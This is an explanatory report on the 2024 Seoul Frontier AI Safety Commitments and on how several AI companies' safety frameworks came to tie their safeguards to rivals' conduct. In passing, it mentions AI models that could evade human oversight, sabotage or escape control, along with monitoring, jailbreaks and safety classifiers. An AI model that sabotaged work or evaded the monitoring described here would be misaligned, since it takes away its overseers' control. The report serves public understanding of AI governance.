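# Competitor clauses in AI safety frameworks and the 2024 Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments

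## What did AI companies promise at Seoul in 2024?

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are a voluntary pledge about severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence. The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced them on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, with sixteen AI companies as signatories. Four more companies had joined by February 2025. Each signatory promised to decide what level of risk from its models would be too high, to publish a document explaining how it would stay below that level, and, as a last resort, not to build or release a model if it could not do so. Several signatories have since written competitor clauses into those documents, which tie their precautions to what rival developers do.

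### The signatories and the legal footing

The Seoul meeting came six months after the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England. Nine of the sixteen original signatories are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google (including Google DeepMind), IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others are Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI of China. Ministers emphasized this geographical spread in that day's UK government press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*.

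On 7 February 2025 officials added names to the list of signatories on the UK government's web page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The regulatory news service MLex (2025) identified the newcomers as the chip designer Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two other important Chinese developers, have neither signed nor published a safety framework, according to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a study from the French non-profit SaferAI.

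The companies "undertake" to develop and deploy frontier AI responsibly "in accordance with the following voluntary commitments". The text has no end date, exit procedure, inspector, penalty for a breach, or procedure for deciding whether a breach has happened. A European code of practice and a Californian law, SB 53, now call for safety frameworks from some of these companies, but those duties come from legislation, not the Seoul commitments.

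The pledge set one hard deadline. Signatories were to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025.

### The terms

A safety framework is a company's published document on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company piloted one that September. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on AI risk, most frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, on cyberattacks, and on models that act autonomously. They typically set if-then rules. If tests show that a model can do a certain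 dangerous thing, the company must have certain protections in place before it goes further.

The Seoul text defines a threshold as the point at which a severe risk, unless mitigated, counts as intolerable. Each company sets its own thresholds, and many frameworks express them as capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger protections. For example, Anthropic's policy of May 2025, excerpted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), had a threshold for models that could significantly help people with only basic technical training make or obtain, and then use, a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

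Safeguards, which the Seoul text mostly calls "mitigations", are measures that reduce a model's risk. Examples include a filter that blocks requests for weapon recipes and security that stops thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model and let anyone who has them run it. Residual risk is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. If the filter catches nearly all requests for recipes but determined users can still trick it occasionally, the residual risk is the harm those users could do.

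The later dispute also depends on the difference between absolute and marginal risk. Absolute risk is the total risk a model poses, whatever other models exist. If a chatbot will coach a novice through making a nerve agent, its absolute risk is the whole danger that people will use the coaching to kill. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to a stated baseline. If a rival's chatbot already gives the same coaching to anyone who asks, the new chatbot may add little risk to a baseline that includes the rival, but it adds a great deal to a baseline with no such chatbots.

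Measured marginal risk therefore depends heavily on the choice of baseline. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) list several baselines that developers and researchers use: human performance on a task, the state of the world in an earlier year, a company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. They consider marginal risk generally easier to measure than absolute risk, because catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence for estimating their total probability. A marginal measure need not involve competitors. For example, OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons compares the help a model gives novices with the tools available in 2021, so the baseline doesn't change when a competitor releases something new.

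### Paragraphs I to VIII

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is an archived copy of the UK government's text, made in September 2024. It consists of a preamble, eight numbered paragraphs under three headings, called "outcomes", and closing definitions. The pledge applies only to frontier AI, which the signatories define as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. A company whose models are much less capable than these could arguably say that the pledge does not cover them.

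In paragraph I, the companies promise to assess risk across a model's life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Their assessments should consider what the model can do, how well the safeguards work and, where appropriate, outside testers' results.

Paragraph II commits the companies to setting thresholds at which a model's severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They must check whether a model has breached a threshold and monitor how close it is to doing so. When choosing thresholds, they should take input from trusted actors, including their home governments as appropriate, keep to relevant international agreements, explain how they decided, and give specific examples of situations that would pose intolerable risk.

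The signatories left "severe" undefined. The closest thing to an official definition is in the Seoul Ministerial Statement, a separate agreement that 27 countries and the European Union signed the next day. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the countries agreed that severe risks could arise if a model gave meaningful help to people seeking chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight. They also aimed to develop shared thresholds, but this plan did not replace the thresholds that each company was to write for itself.

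Under paragraph III, each company promises to explain how it will find and apply safeguards "to keep risks within defined thresholds". The text's examples are changes to a system's behaviour and robust security for unreleased model weights.

Under Paragraph IV, companies must set out explicit processes for when a model reaches or passes a threshold. These include processes to continue developing and deploying "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds", which leaves each company to judge its own residual risk. "In the extreme", if no mitigations can bring the risks under the thresholds, the companies promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

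For example, a company might declare that a model able to coach novices in making nerve agents poses an intolerable risk unless safeguards contain it, then find in tests that its new model can do this. It would build a filter and have its own testers try to get past it. If the company concluded that the remaining risk was below the threshold, it could release the model. Otherwise, it would strengthen the filter, restrict who may use the model, or try something else. If nothing worked, its pledge would bar it from releasing the model or developing it further.

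This sequence is simplest to follow when the threshold is a level of risk. A capability threshold adds a step, because a filter does not remove the capability of the model behind it. The model stays over the threshold, and the company has to assess whether its safeguards are good enough for a model with that capability. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, the company does not deploy a model that reaches its "High" capability level until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks.

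The stopping pledge has no exception for cost, delay or the behaviour of other developers. It also sets no method for measuring the "risks" in question. The words "absolute" and "marginal" do not appear in the Seoul text.

In paragraph V, the companies promise to keep investing in all of this, including in ways to monitor whether safeguards remain adequate, and to take account of emerging best practice and international standards. In paragraph VI, they promise to "adhere to the commitments outlined in I-V" and to assign the roles, responsibilities and resources needed to do so. Publishing a document that covers the required topics is therefore not enough to meet the commitments.

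In paragraph VII, companies promise to be publicly transparent about how they implement paragraphs I to VI. They may withhold details if publishing them would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should still share those details with trusted actors, including their home governments, as appropriate. In paragraph VIII, they promise to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments, academics and the public take part in assessing each company's risks, its framework and its adherence to that framework.

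### Two passages that leave room

According to the preamble, the companies' approaches "to meeting Outcomes 1, 2 and 3 may evolve in the future" because the science is still developing. These approaches are detailed in paragraphs I to VIII. When they change, the companies "will provide transparency on this, including their reasons, through public updates". It is disputed how much the companies may change, and in particular whether they may change the stopping pledge itself.

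The other passage is in the closing definitions, which let companies base their thresholds on what a model is able to do, estimates of its risk, the safeguards in place, the setting in which people use it, "and/or other relevant risk factors". The last item is open-ended, and people disagree about whether a rival's conduct could count as a relevant risk factor. The next sentence reads, "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but it does not specify who would make that assessment.

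### How people described the pledge at the time

Some of those who welcomed the commitments emphasized the promise to stop if the risks became too great. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Prize winner who led the international scientific report on AI safety, singled out the companies' commitment to "halt their models where they present extreme risks" until they could make them safe. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, spoke of "red lines" beyond which AI development would be unacceptably dangerous without adequate safeguards. Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, said at the close of the summit that, for companies, the agreements were about "establishing thresholds of risk beyond which they won't release their models".

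Others stressed room for revision. Anna Makanju of OpenAI was "particularly glad" of the emphasis on refining approaches alongside the science. Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto praised the flexibility to allow for change, and Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, said that companies must keep adapting their frameworks to science and society's expectations. Both the firm and the flexible readings were therefore public from the first day. Nobody quoted in the government's press release cited a competitor's carelessness as a reason for revision.

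Bengio added that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany a voluntary commitment. Jamie Moles of the security company ExtraHop went further, calling the pledge "a classic case of empty promises" in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. For its own article titled *AI Seoul Summit*, Computer Weekly asked the UK's technology department whether voluntary promises were enough, given reports that three of the four developers that had agreed at Bletchley to open their models to government testing before release had not yet done so. The department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

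### Who has published a framework

When METR first compared safety frameworks, in August 2024, it had three to work with. The March 2025 edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covered twelve, ten from the original sixteen signatories and two from the late joiners Magic and Nvidia. More than half of the twelve date from 2025, according to a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), so most were published within weeks of the Paris deadline.

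The Midas Project, an American watchdog, graded the original sixteen companies just after the deadline and found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every component of the pledge, including Meta, even though it had published a framework that month. Anthropic's B- was the best grade and six companies received an F, according to the watchdog's announcement in the Journal of Cyber Policy, *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, summarized The Midas Project's tracker as showing six companies in full compliance, four in partial compliance and six falling short.

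In December 2025 METR again counted twelve frameworks. According to its running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six signatories had published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Williams and colleagues count thirteen frameworks because they include one from Shanghai AI Lab, which is not a signatory.

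METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Only the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft had both, and Cohere's had neither. There is less evidence on whether companies follow their frameworks, and some of it comes from the companies themselves. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), one of the entries behind the non-profit's company ratings, listed Anthropic's framework as substantially implemented, based on the company's own survey answers, and OpenAI's as still in progress. The extent of implementation at Google DeepMind and Meta was unclear.

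The latest check is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to 3 June 2026. Sixteen months after the deadline, its first recommendation to both Mistral AI and Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai) is still to publish a full safety framework.

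## Which companies may lower safeguards because of a rival, and since when?

Six companies that signed at Seoul have tied their safety frameworks to what rivals do: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The count comes from Williams and colleagues, who in October 2025 found at least six frameworks that compare risk with competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly. Anthropic and OpenAI went furthest and wrote permission to lower their safeguards into their frameworks. Google DeepMind considers rivals' weaker precautions when it decides whether its own are good enough. Meta made the comparison part of the definition of its highest threshold, while Microsoft and Amazon only compare a model with the tools people already have. Only one of these provisions, a narrow one, predates the Seoul commitments.

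### Before Seoul

Three signatories already had a safety framework when they made the pledge on 21 May 2024. Under Anthropic's, published in September 2023, the company might loosen its own restrictions in an "extreme emergency", but only "in consultation with governmental authorities". Its example was "a clearly bad actor" building ever more powerful AI so recklessly that an "imminent global catastrophe" was likely unless somebody stopped it, and where AI itself would help with the defence.

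This is an argument from self-defence, in which the world might urgently need a stronger model and Anthropic's usual precautions might delay it. A rival that merely sold a poorly guarded chatbot would not have qualified.

OpenAI (2023) published the first version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023. Under the rules METR excerpted, OpenAI rated each model's risk after safeguards as low, medium, high or critical. It could deploy only models rated medium or below, and continue developing only those rated high or below. Google DeepMind published version 1.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul commitments. Williams and colleagues found no comparison with competitors' models in either document, so both companies signed at Seoul with frameworks that had no competitor clause.

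### October 2024: Anthropic widens its exception

Anthropic made the first change after Seoul on 15 October 2024, when it published version 2.0 of its policy. The new clause applied if another frontier developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, in a way that posed "a serious risk for the world". Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", the protections that a threshold triggers, in that case. It reasoned that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small".

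Almost every condition is looser than in 2023. The 2023 clause required a "clearly bad actor" and an imminent global catastrophe, while the later one required only another frontier developer and a serious risk. That developer did not need to have finished its dangerous model, only to be "on track" to do so. The later clause also dropped the requirement that AI help with the defence. It replaced the self-defence argument with one based on marginal risk, meaning the risk a company adds to what careless rivals already create.

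Anthropic also changed the role it gave governments. In 2023 it promised to consult them about loosening its restrictions. Under the 2024 clause, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, its own included, and "invest significantly" in persuading the US government to regulate. The clause set no floor below which Anthropic's safeguards could not fall, and no standard of proof for judging the rival. It stayed in the policy through the May 2025 revision, until Anthropic rewrote the whole document in February 2026.

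### February 2025: the frameworks for the Paris deadline

The next four provisions appeared in February, around the Paris deadline. Meta released its first framework on 3 February, and Google DeepMind released the second version of its own a day later. Amazon published its framework on 10 February, the day the summit opened, and Microsoft published one the same month. These companies therefore included the comparisons with rivals in the documents they published to meet the pledge.

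Meta's framework had no clause about lowering safeguards. Meta compared a model with the alternatives earlier, when testing whether it was dangerous enough to trigger the strictest rule. The company listed threat scenarios, which described how a model could lead to a catastrophe such as a large-scale biological attack. A model counted as "critical" only if it would "uniquely enable" one of these scenarios. The framework's appendix, as quoted by Williams and colleagues, defined this to mean that the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Meta promised to "stop development" if a model was critical and safeguards could not fix the problem.

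If Meta trained the only model able to coach novices through making a nerve agent, an attack by those novices would not occur without it. The model would therefore be critical, and Meta would have to stop unless it could contain the risk. But if a rival had already released an equally able model with a weak filter, novices could use that model to carry out the same attack. Meta's model would no longer be essential to the attack, so it would not be critical under the definition and the duty to stop would not arise.

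In this second case, Meta would not have to announce anything or show that the total risk had stayed the same, because formally it would not be making an exception. If two companies with equally dangerous models both used Meta's definition, each could also point to the other's model and conclude that its own was not critical.

Below "critical", Meta had a "high" threshold, which depended on how much a model helped towards a threat scenario. The rule for a high-risk model was "Do not release". A dangerous model that had lost its critical status because of a rival could still have been classed as high-risk. Meta could then have continued developing it, but not released it until safeguards had reduced the risk. Williams and colleagues note that Meta did not make clear how it would apply the uniqueness test in practice, so it is hard to be more exact.

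In version 2.0 of its framework, **Google DeepMind** (2025) added that its own adoption of the protocols "may depend on" whether other organisations in the field adopted similar ones. "Protocols" here covers more or less everything in a safety framework, including the tests, the thresholds and the responses to them. Read literally, the sentence made the whole framework conditional on the behaviour of the industry. Google DeepMind did not specify how many organisations would have to fall short, or by how much, and did not promise to tell anyone if it held back for this reason.

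Microsoft and Amazon are weaker cases. Microsoft rates a model's dangerous capabilities from low to critical, partly by considering its "marginal capability uplift" over currently available tools, including open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. Each powerful open release could therefore make Microsoft's next model seem less dangerous by comparison and lower its rating, which informs the choice of safeguards. But the comparison is one input to a broader judgement, and Microsoft wrote nothing about relaxing its precautions because a rival had been careless.

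Amazon's thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks depend on whether a model gives "material uplift" beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search". Williams and colleagues observe that existing tools might include other companies' models. That reading is possible, but Amazon's only example, internet search, does not particularly suggest it.

### April 2025: OpenAI sets conditions

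On 15 April 2025 OpenAI replaced its 2023 framework with a second version that has a section headed "Marginal risk". This section is the most detailed competitor clause, and the only one that lists the conditions the company must meet before using it.

In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the trigger for lowering safeguards is that another frontier developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability "without instituting comparable safeguards to the ones we have committed to". A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and its Critical threshold if it opens an unprecedented new route. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks these levels in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement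 (the use of AI to speed up AI research).

Once the trigger has occurred, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" that it requires. The verb "lower" does not appear, but the conditions would make little sense if the adjustment were upwards. There are five of them:

- OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that the rival has in fact done this.
- It must assess that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
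- It must publicly acknowledge that it is making the adjustment.
- It must keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer".
- It must share information to back up the claim that its safeguards are still the stronger ones.

The adjustment also applies only "in that capability area". If a rival released a poorly guarded model that was good at hacking, OpenAI could relax its cybersecurity safeguards but not its biological ones.

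The conditions do constrain OpenAI, and Anthropic's clause at the time had no equivalent for most of them, but they still leave OpenAI considerable discretion. The company does the confirming and assessing itself, and it does not say with whom it would share the information. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival is also easy to meet if the rival has almost no safeguards. In practice, most of the constraint would have to come from the condition about overall risk.

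At OpenAI, an internal body called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can do so without the group's participation. A committee of the board oversees these decisions, and the board may reverse them.

OpenAI's stated reason is that a careless release elsewhere could make severe harm much more likely whatever OpenAI does, so its own safeguards would achieve less. If someone planning a cyberattack can get the same help from another company's model, a strict filter on OpenAI's model prevents fewer attacks. OpenAI adds that it would stay ahead of the rival "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety", which suggests it saw that danger in its own clause. None of the frameworks mentions the other obvious motive, which is that safeguards take time and money and may put a careful company at a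 disadvantage.

OpenAI's presentation of the change contains two small discrepancies. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the new version, OpenAI wrote that the clause is triggered when another developer "releases" a high-risk system, but under the framework itself developing one is enough. OpenAI also listed the clause in the framework's change log under "Clarify our focus on marginal risk", although Williams and colleagues found no comparison with competitors' models in the 2023 version to clarify.

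A less conspicuous passage may matter more in everyday use. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the model's capability, the associated risks, the safeguards themselves, and "the baseline risk from other deployments". To assess that baseline, the group reviews other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds and any public evidence of their safeguards. The five conditions do not apply to this step. A rival's weak safeguards could therefore make OpenAI's existing ones look sufficient without OpenAI formally changing its requirements. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, so outsiders might learn of the comparison.

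### Google DeepMind's later versions

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, dated 22 September 2025, no longer contained the sentence making adoption of the protocols depend on others. It had two narrower provisions about rivals, and both remain word for word in the current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026.

One concerns the effectiveness of safeguards. Google DeepMind calls the safety of frontier models "a global public good" and argues that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless developers apply them broadly. It says its own use of these safeguards would effectively reduce the risk to society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". This could justify doing less, but unlike the deleted sentence, it does not say that Google DeepMind might do less.

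The other provision does allow Google DeepMind to adjust the level of security against model weight theft that the framework recommends for each capability threshold. The company may do so if, for example, a model's capabilities are not "meaningfully different from other publicly available models that have weaker security". It explains that higher security then has limited marginal benefit. A thief could get an equivalent model from a less guarded source instead of stealing Google's.

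Version 3.1 also lets Google DeepMind take rivals into account when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Before releasing a model that has crossed a threshold for misuse, the company assesses the residual risk, and may consider what other public models can do and how well their developers have protected them. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Google DeepMind can also accept its existing security measures if they are at least as strong as those protecting comparable models elsewhere, whereas OpenAI's clause requires OpenAI to do better than its rivals.

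Google's misuse thresholds use a baseline without generative AI, so a competitor's release cannot stop a Google model from crossing one, as it could have under Meta's 2025 definition. The comparison with rivals comes later, when Google assesses whether its safeguards are enough. For models that could automate AI research or escape human control, the framework's list of factors to weigh before deployment leaves out rivals' safeguards, although the security comparison still applies.

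The strongest statement about collective action concerns a model that could fully automate the work of any Google research team improving AI, at roughly the same cost. Google DeepMind thinks theft of such a model could be catastrophic and recommends exceptional security despite the harm to innovation, but it emphasises that this level of security "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole".

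Version 3.1 was the only one of the four versions published without a press release, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent review in the newsletter Frontier Risk.

### Meta's 2026 rewrite

Meta published a second version of its framework under a new name on 7 April 2026. The two main changes have opposing effects, as the new version reduces the comparison with rivals but also weakens the promise to stop.

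Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute to" as the primary standard for the high and critical thresholds, according to its change log. A model substantially contributes if it is "a material factor" in an outcome. Two equally dangerous models can both be material factors, so a rival's release no longer exempts Meta's model from these thresholds. In the nerve agent example, Meta's model would now reach at least the high threshold whatever the rival had done.

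Meta still uses the old test in one place. A model is critical if continuing to develop it could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, or if deploying it could "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment. A rival's equally capable model could still keep Meta's model from meeting the second condition, but this would matter less than before. For both high and critical models, safeguards must now bring the risk down to "moderate or lower" before deployment, so moving from critical to high would mainly spare Meta the extra conditions on further development. Meta has also dropped the sentence that defined a critical model as one without which the scenario would not occur.

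Rivals' models can still affect the results of uplift studies. Meta's glossary says such a study compares people who have access to a frontier model with a control group that has only existing resources, including "existing AI models". The more capable and less guarded those existing models are, the smaller the measured difference is likely to be.

Meta weakened its wording on stopping development in 2026. In 2025, it wrote that if a model had reached the critical threshold and the company could not mitigate the risk, "we will stop development" and apply the listed measures. The corresponding 2026 sentence mentions only the measures. In the change log, the response to a critical model changed from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and the response to a high-risk one from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

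How much this changes in substance is debatable. Meta still writes that it will continue developing a critical model only if validated safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Logically, it would have to stop if it could not meet that condition, but it no longer says so explicitly. Meta's announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), calls the new framework "more rigorous". That is fair for the uniqueness test, but less clearly so for the removal of "Stop".

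### OpenAI's framework in 2026

OpenAI's position is less settled. On 28 May 2026 it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices line up with California's law and the EU's code of practice. OpenAI (2026) wrote at the time that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The same day, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra had met the threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so. *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025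 announcement when it referred to the framework.

The April 2025 text commits OpenAI to "halt further development" of Critical models until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The competitor clause also covers Critical capability, and OpenAI did not explain in 2025 how the two provisions would interact if a rival reached that level first with weak safeguards. The rewrite could keep, change or drop either provision.

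### The provisions side by side

Every row except the first dates from after the Seoul pledge.

| Company | Date | What triggers it | What may change | Conditions attached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor close to causing global catastrophe | Its own restrictions | Consult governments |
| Anthropic | October 2024, kept in May 2025 | Another developer passes a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards, and poses a serious risk | Required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk; press the US government to regulate |
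| Meta | February 2025 | The threat scenario could occur without Meta's model | Whether the model is critical, and so whether Meta must stop | None |
| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | Other organisations do not adopt similar protocols | Adoption of its own protocols | None |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Available tools, including open-weights models, already offer similar help | The model's risk rating | None |
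| Amazon | February 2025 | Existing tools, possibly including rivals' models, already offer similar help | Whether the model crosses a threshold | None |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | A rival develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Safeguards required in that capability area | Rigorous confirmation; no meaningful rise in overall risk; public acknowledgment; safeguards stronger than the rival's; shared evidence |
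| Google DeepMind | September 2025, kept in April 2026 | Similar public models have weaker security | Recommended security level | None specific to the clause |
| Google DeepMind | Wording of April 2026 | Similar public models have weaker safeguards against misuse | How much residual risk it attributes to its own release | Internal review before release |
| Meta | April 2026 | Deployment would not "uniquely enable" a scenario | Whether the model is critical or only high-risk | Safeguards must still reduce the risk to moderate or lower before deployment |

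## What did Anthropic change in 2026, and why?

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its general promise not to train or deploy a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. The competitor clause of October 2024 had already let it lower those safeguards. The new policy, version 3.0, lists the precautions Anthropic will take whatever its rivals do. Anthropic promises to delay its models to put stricter precautions in place in only two situations, both of which depend on its rivals.

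### The policy before the rewrite

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version under the old design, described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause catastrophic harm unless the company's safety and security measures would keep the risks acceptable.

Under the commitment, if a model reached a capability threshold, Anthropic had to apply the matching AI Safety Level (ASL), a set of protections against misuse and theft. From October 2024, it also had to make a positive case that a model was far enough from the next threshold, and err on the side of caution if it couldn't. In May 2025, Anthropic decided it could no longer make that case for chemical and biological weapons, and activated the ASL-3 protections. These included classifiers that read users' requests and the model's answers and block the dangerous ones.

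Anthropic had defined ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely blank, hoping to fill them in once it understood more capable models better. It had nevertheless promised not to train or deploy models at those levels until it met standards it had not yet written.

### What Anthropic will do alone

The core of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) is a table of four capability thresholds. For each, the table gives Anthropic's own plan and its "industry-wide recommendations", what it thinks every leading developer would have to do to keep the risk of catastrophe low. The recommendations will guide Anthropic's planning and lobbying, but Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

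| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for all developers |
|---|---|---|
| Models that help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep the ASL-3 protections or better ones | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Models that help make new kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Extend protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses; advise policymakers on the worst threats | Protections that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to defeat |
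| Models with enough access and autonomy to carry out serious sabotage | Describe the models, the monitoring and the risk in public reports | A strong argument that the models will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
| Models that automate or greatly speed up AI research | Ambitious security research; logs of all critical development work, which AI systems check; alignment tests; better internal attack testing; public reports | A strong argument that no user, thief or insider could cause a catastrophe with the models, and that the models are unlikely to cause one themselves |

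Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations for the known weapons and for sabotage, but does not guarantee it. In the other two rows, its plan falls well short of the recommendations. For example, if a model could replace one of the few specialists able to design a new pathogen, its developer would need, under the recommendation, a strong argument that even a well-funded team could neither steal the model nor trick it into helping. Under its own plan, Anthropic would extend its existing filters and security to the new danger and inform policymakers. It could then release the model without that argument, as long as it publicly described the shortfall.

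The new policy is firmer in one respect than the 2024 clause it replaced, which set no minimum for Anthropic's safeguards. The company now says it will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections regardless of what rivals do. The new policy therefore keeps the existing protections but drops the promise about future ones.

Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety targets that it calls public goals and "not hard commitments". One of them, set in February 2026, was to find jailbreaks (ways of tricking a model past its safeguards) at least as well as all the outside hackers in its reward programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company reached this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic both sets the goals and judges whether it has met them. It promises to try not to weaken a goal simply because it has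 failed to reach it.

### Three situations that depend on rivals

The promises about competitors are in Appendix A. Its two promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, those that cross the threshold for automating AI research. A model that crossed only a weapons threshold would not trigger them.

If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It will delay development and deployment until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. The duty to delay therefore ends if a rival catches up, even if Anthropic has not yet contained the risk.

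Anthropic makes a different promise if it has "strong evidence" that every competitor with a highly capable model, or one on the way, can make strong arguments that it has contained the risk. Anthropic will then match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, as far as it can judge, and delay its own models until it does.

Anthropic's last promise is to make "a significant effort" to catch up if a competitor adopts an individual safeguard that is significantly better than Anthropic's and Anthropic could do the same at similar or lower cost. It will not necessarily delay anything in the meantime.

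### How the default reversed

Anthropic's old policy set a strict rule that the company could relax if a rival was careless. Under the new policy, Anthropic follows its own plan and has to do more only if it is clearly ahead or its rivals are careful.

In a hypothetical case, Anthropic and two rivals are all about to have models that can automate AI research. One rival guards its model well and the other hardly at all. Neither of Anthropic's promises to delay applies, because it has no lead and not all its competitors are careful. It might have to copy one of the careful rival's safeguards if it is easy to adopt, but it could proceed before doing so. The 2024 clause would probably also have let it proceed, after acknowledging the overall risk.

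The two policies differ more when Anthropic does not know how careful its competitors are. The old policy gave it no grounds for lowering its safeguards in that case, while Appendix A imposes no duty to delay. Anthropic concedes in the appendix that in many cases it "will not have enough information" to tell whether a scenario applies. The duty to delay that arises when all competitors are careful also lapses if one of them is careless.

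Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting of version 3.0, has defended this choice. Companies know little about each other's safeguards, and even less about models that rivals use only internally. He argues that if Anthropic promised to pause unless it had proof of its rivals' behaviour, it might commit itself to a large sacrifice that nobody thought useful. He regards the appendix mainly as a signal of intentions, with small benefits and small drawbacks.

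OpenAI's clause requires it to stay more protective than the rival whose lax safety practices it cites. Anthropic does not promise this and says only that it broadly expects to lead the industry in practices that reduce risk.

### Risk Reports and the new approvals

Anthropic now mostly promises to explain itself instead of promising to stop. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report on its public models and on internal models that may pose significant additional risks. In it, the company assesses the absolute risk that remains from each type of threat after its safeguards, discusses whether it has crossed any of the thresholds and whether it meets its own recommendations for them, and explains whether the benefits justify the risks. The chapter on misaligned models in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, breaks its argument into eight numbered claims and then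 lists weaknesses in it.

Anthropic says it will acknowledge when a model poses significant risks "in absolute terms", even if the model adds little to the risk that other developers' models already pose. Anthropic can therefore cite a rival's recklessness as a reason to go ahead, but not as a reason to call its own model safe.

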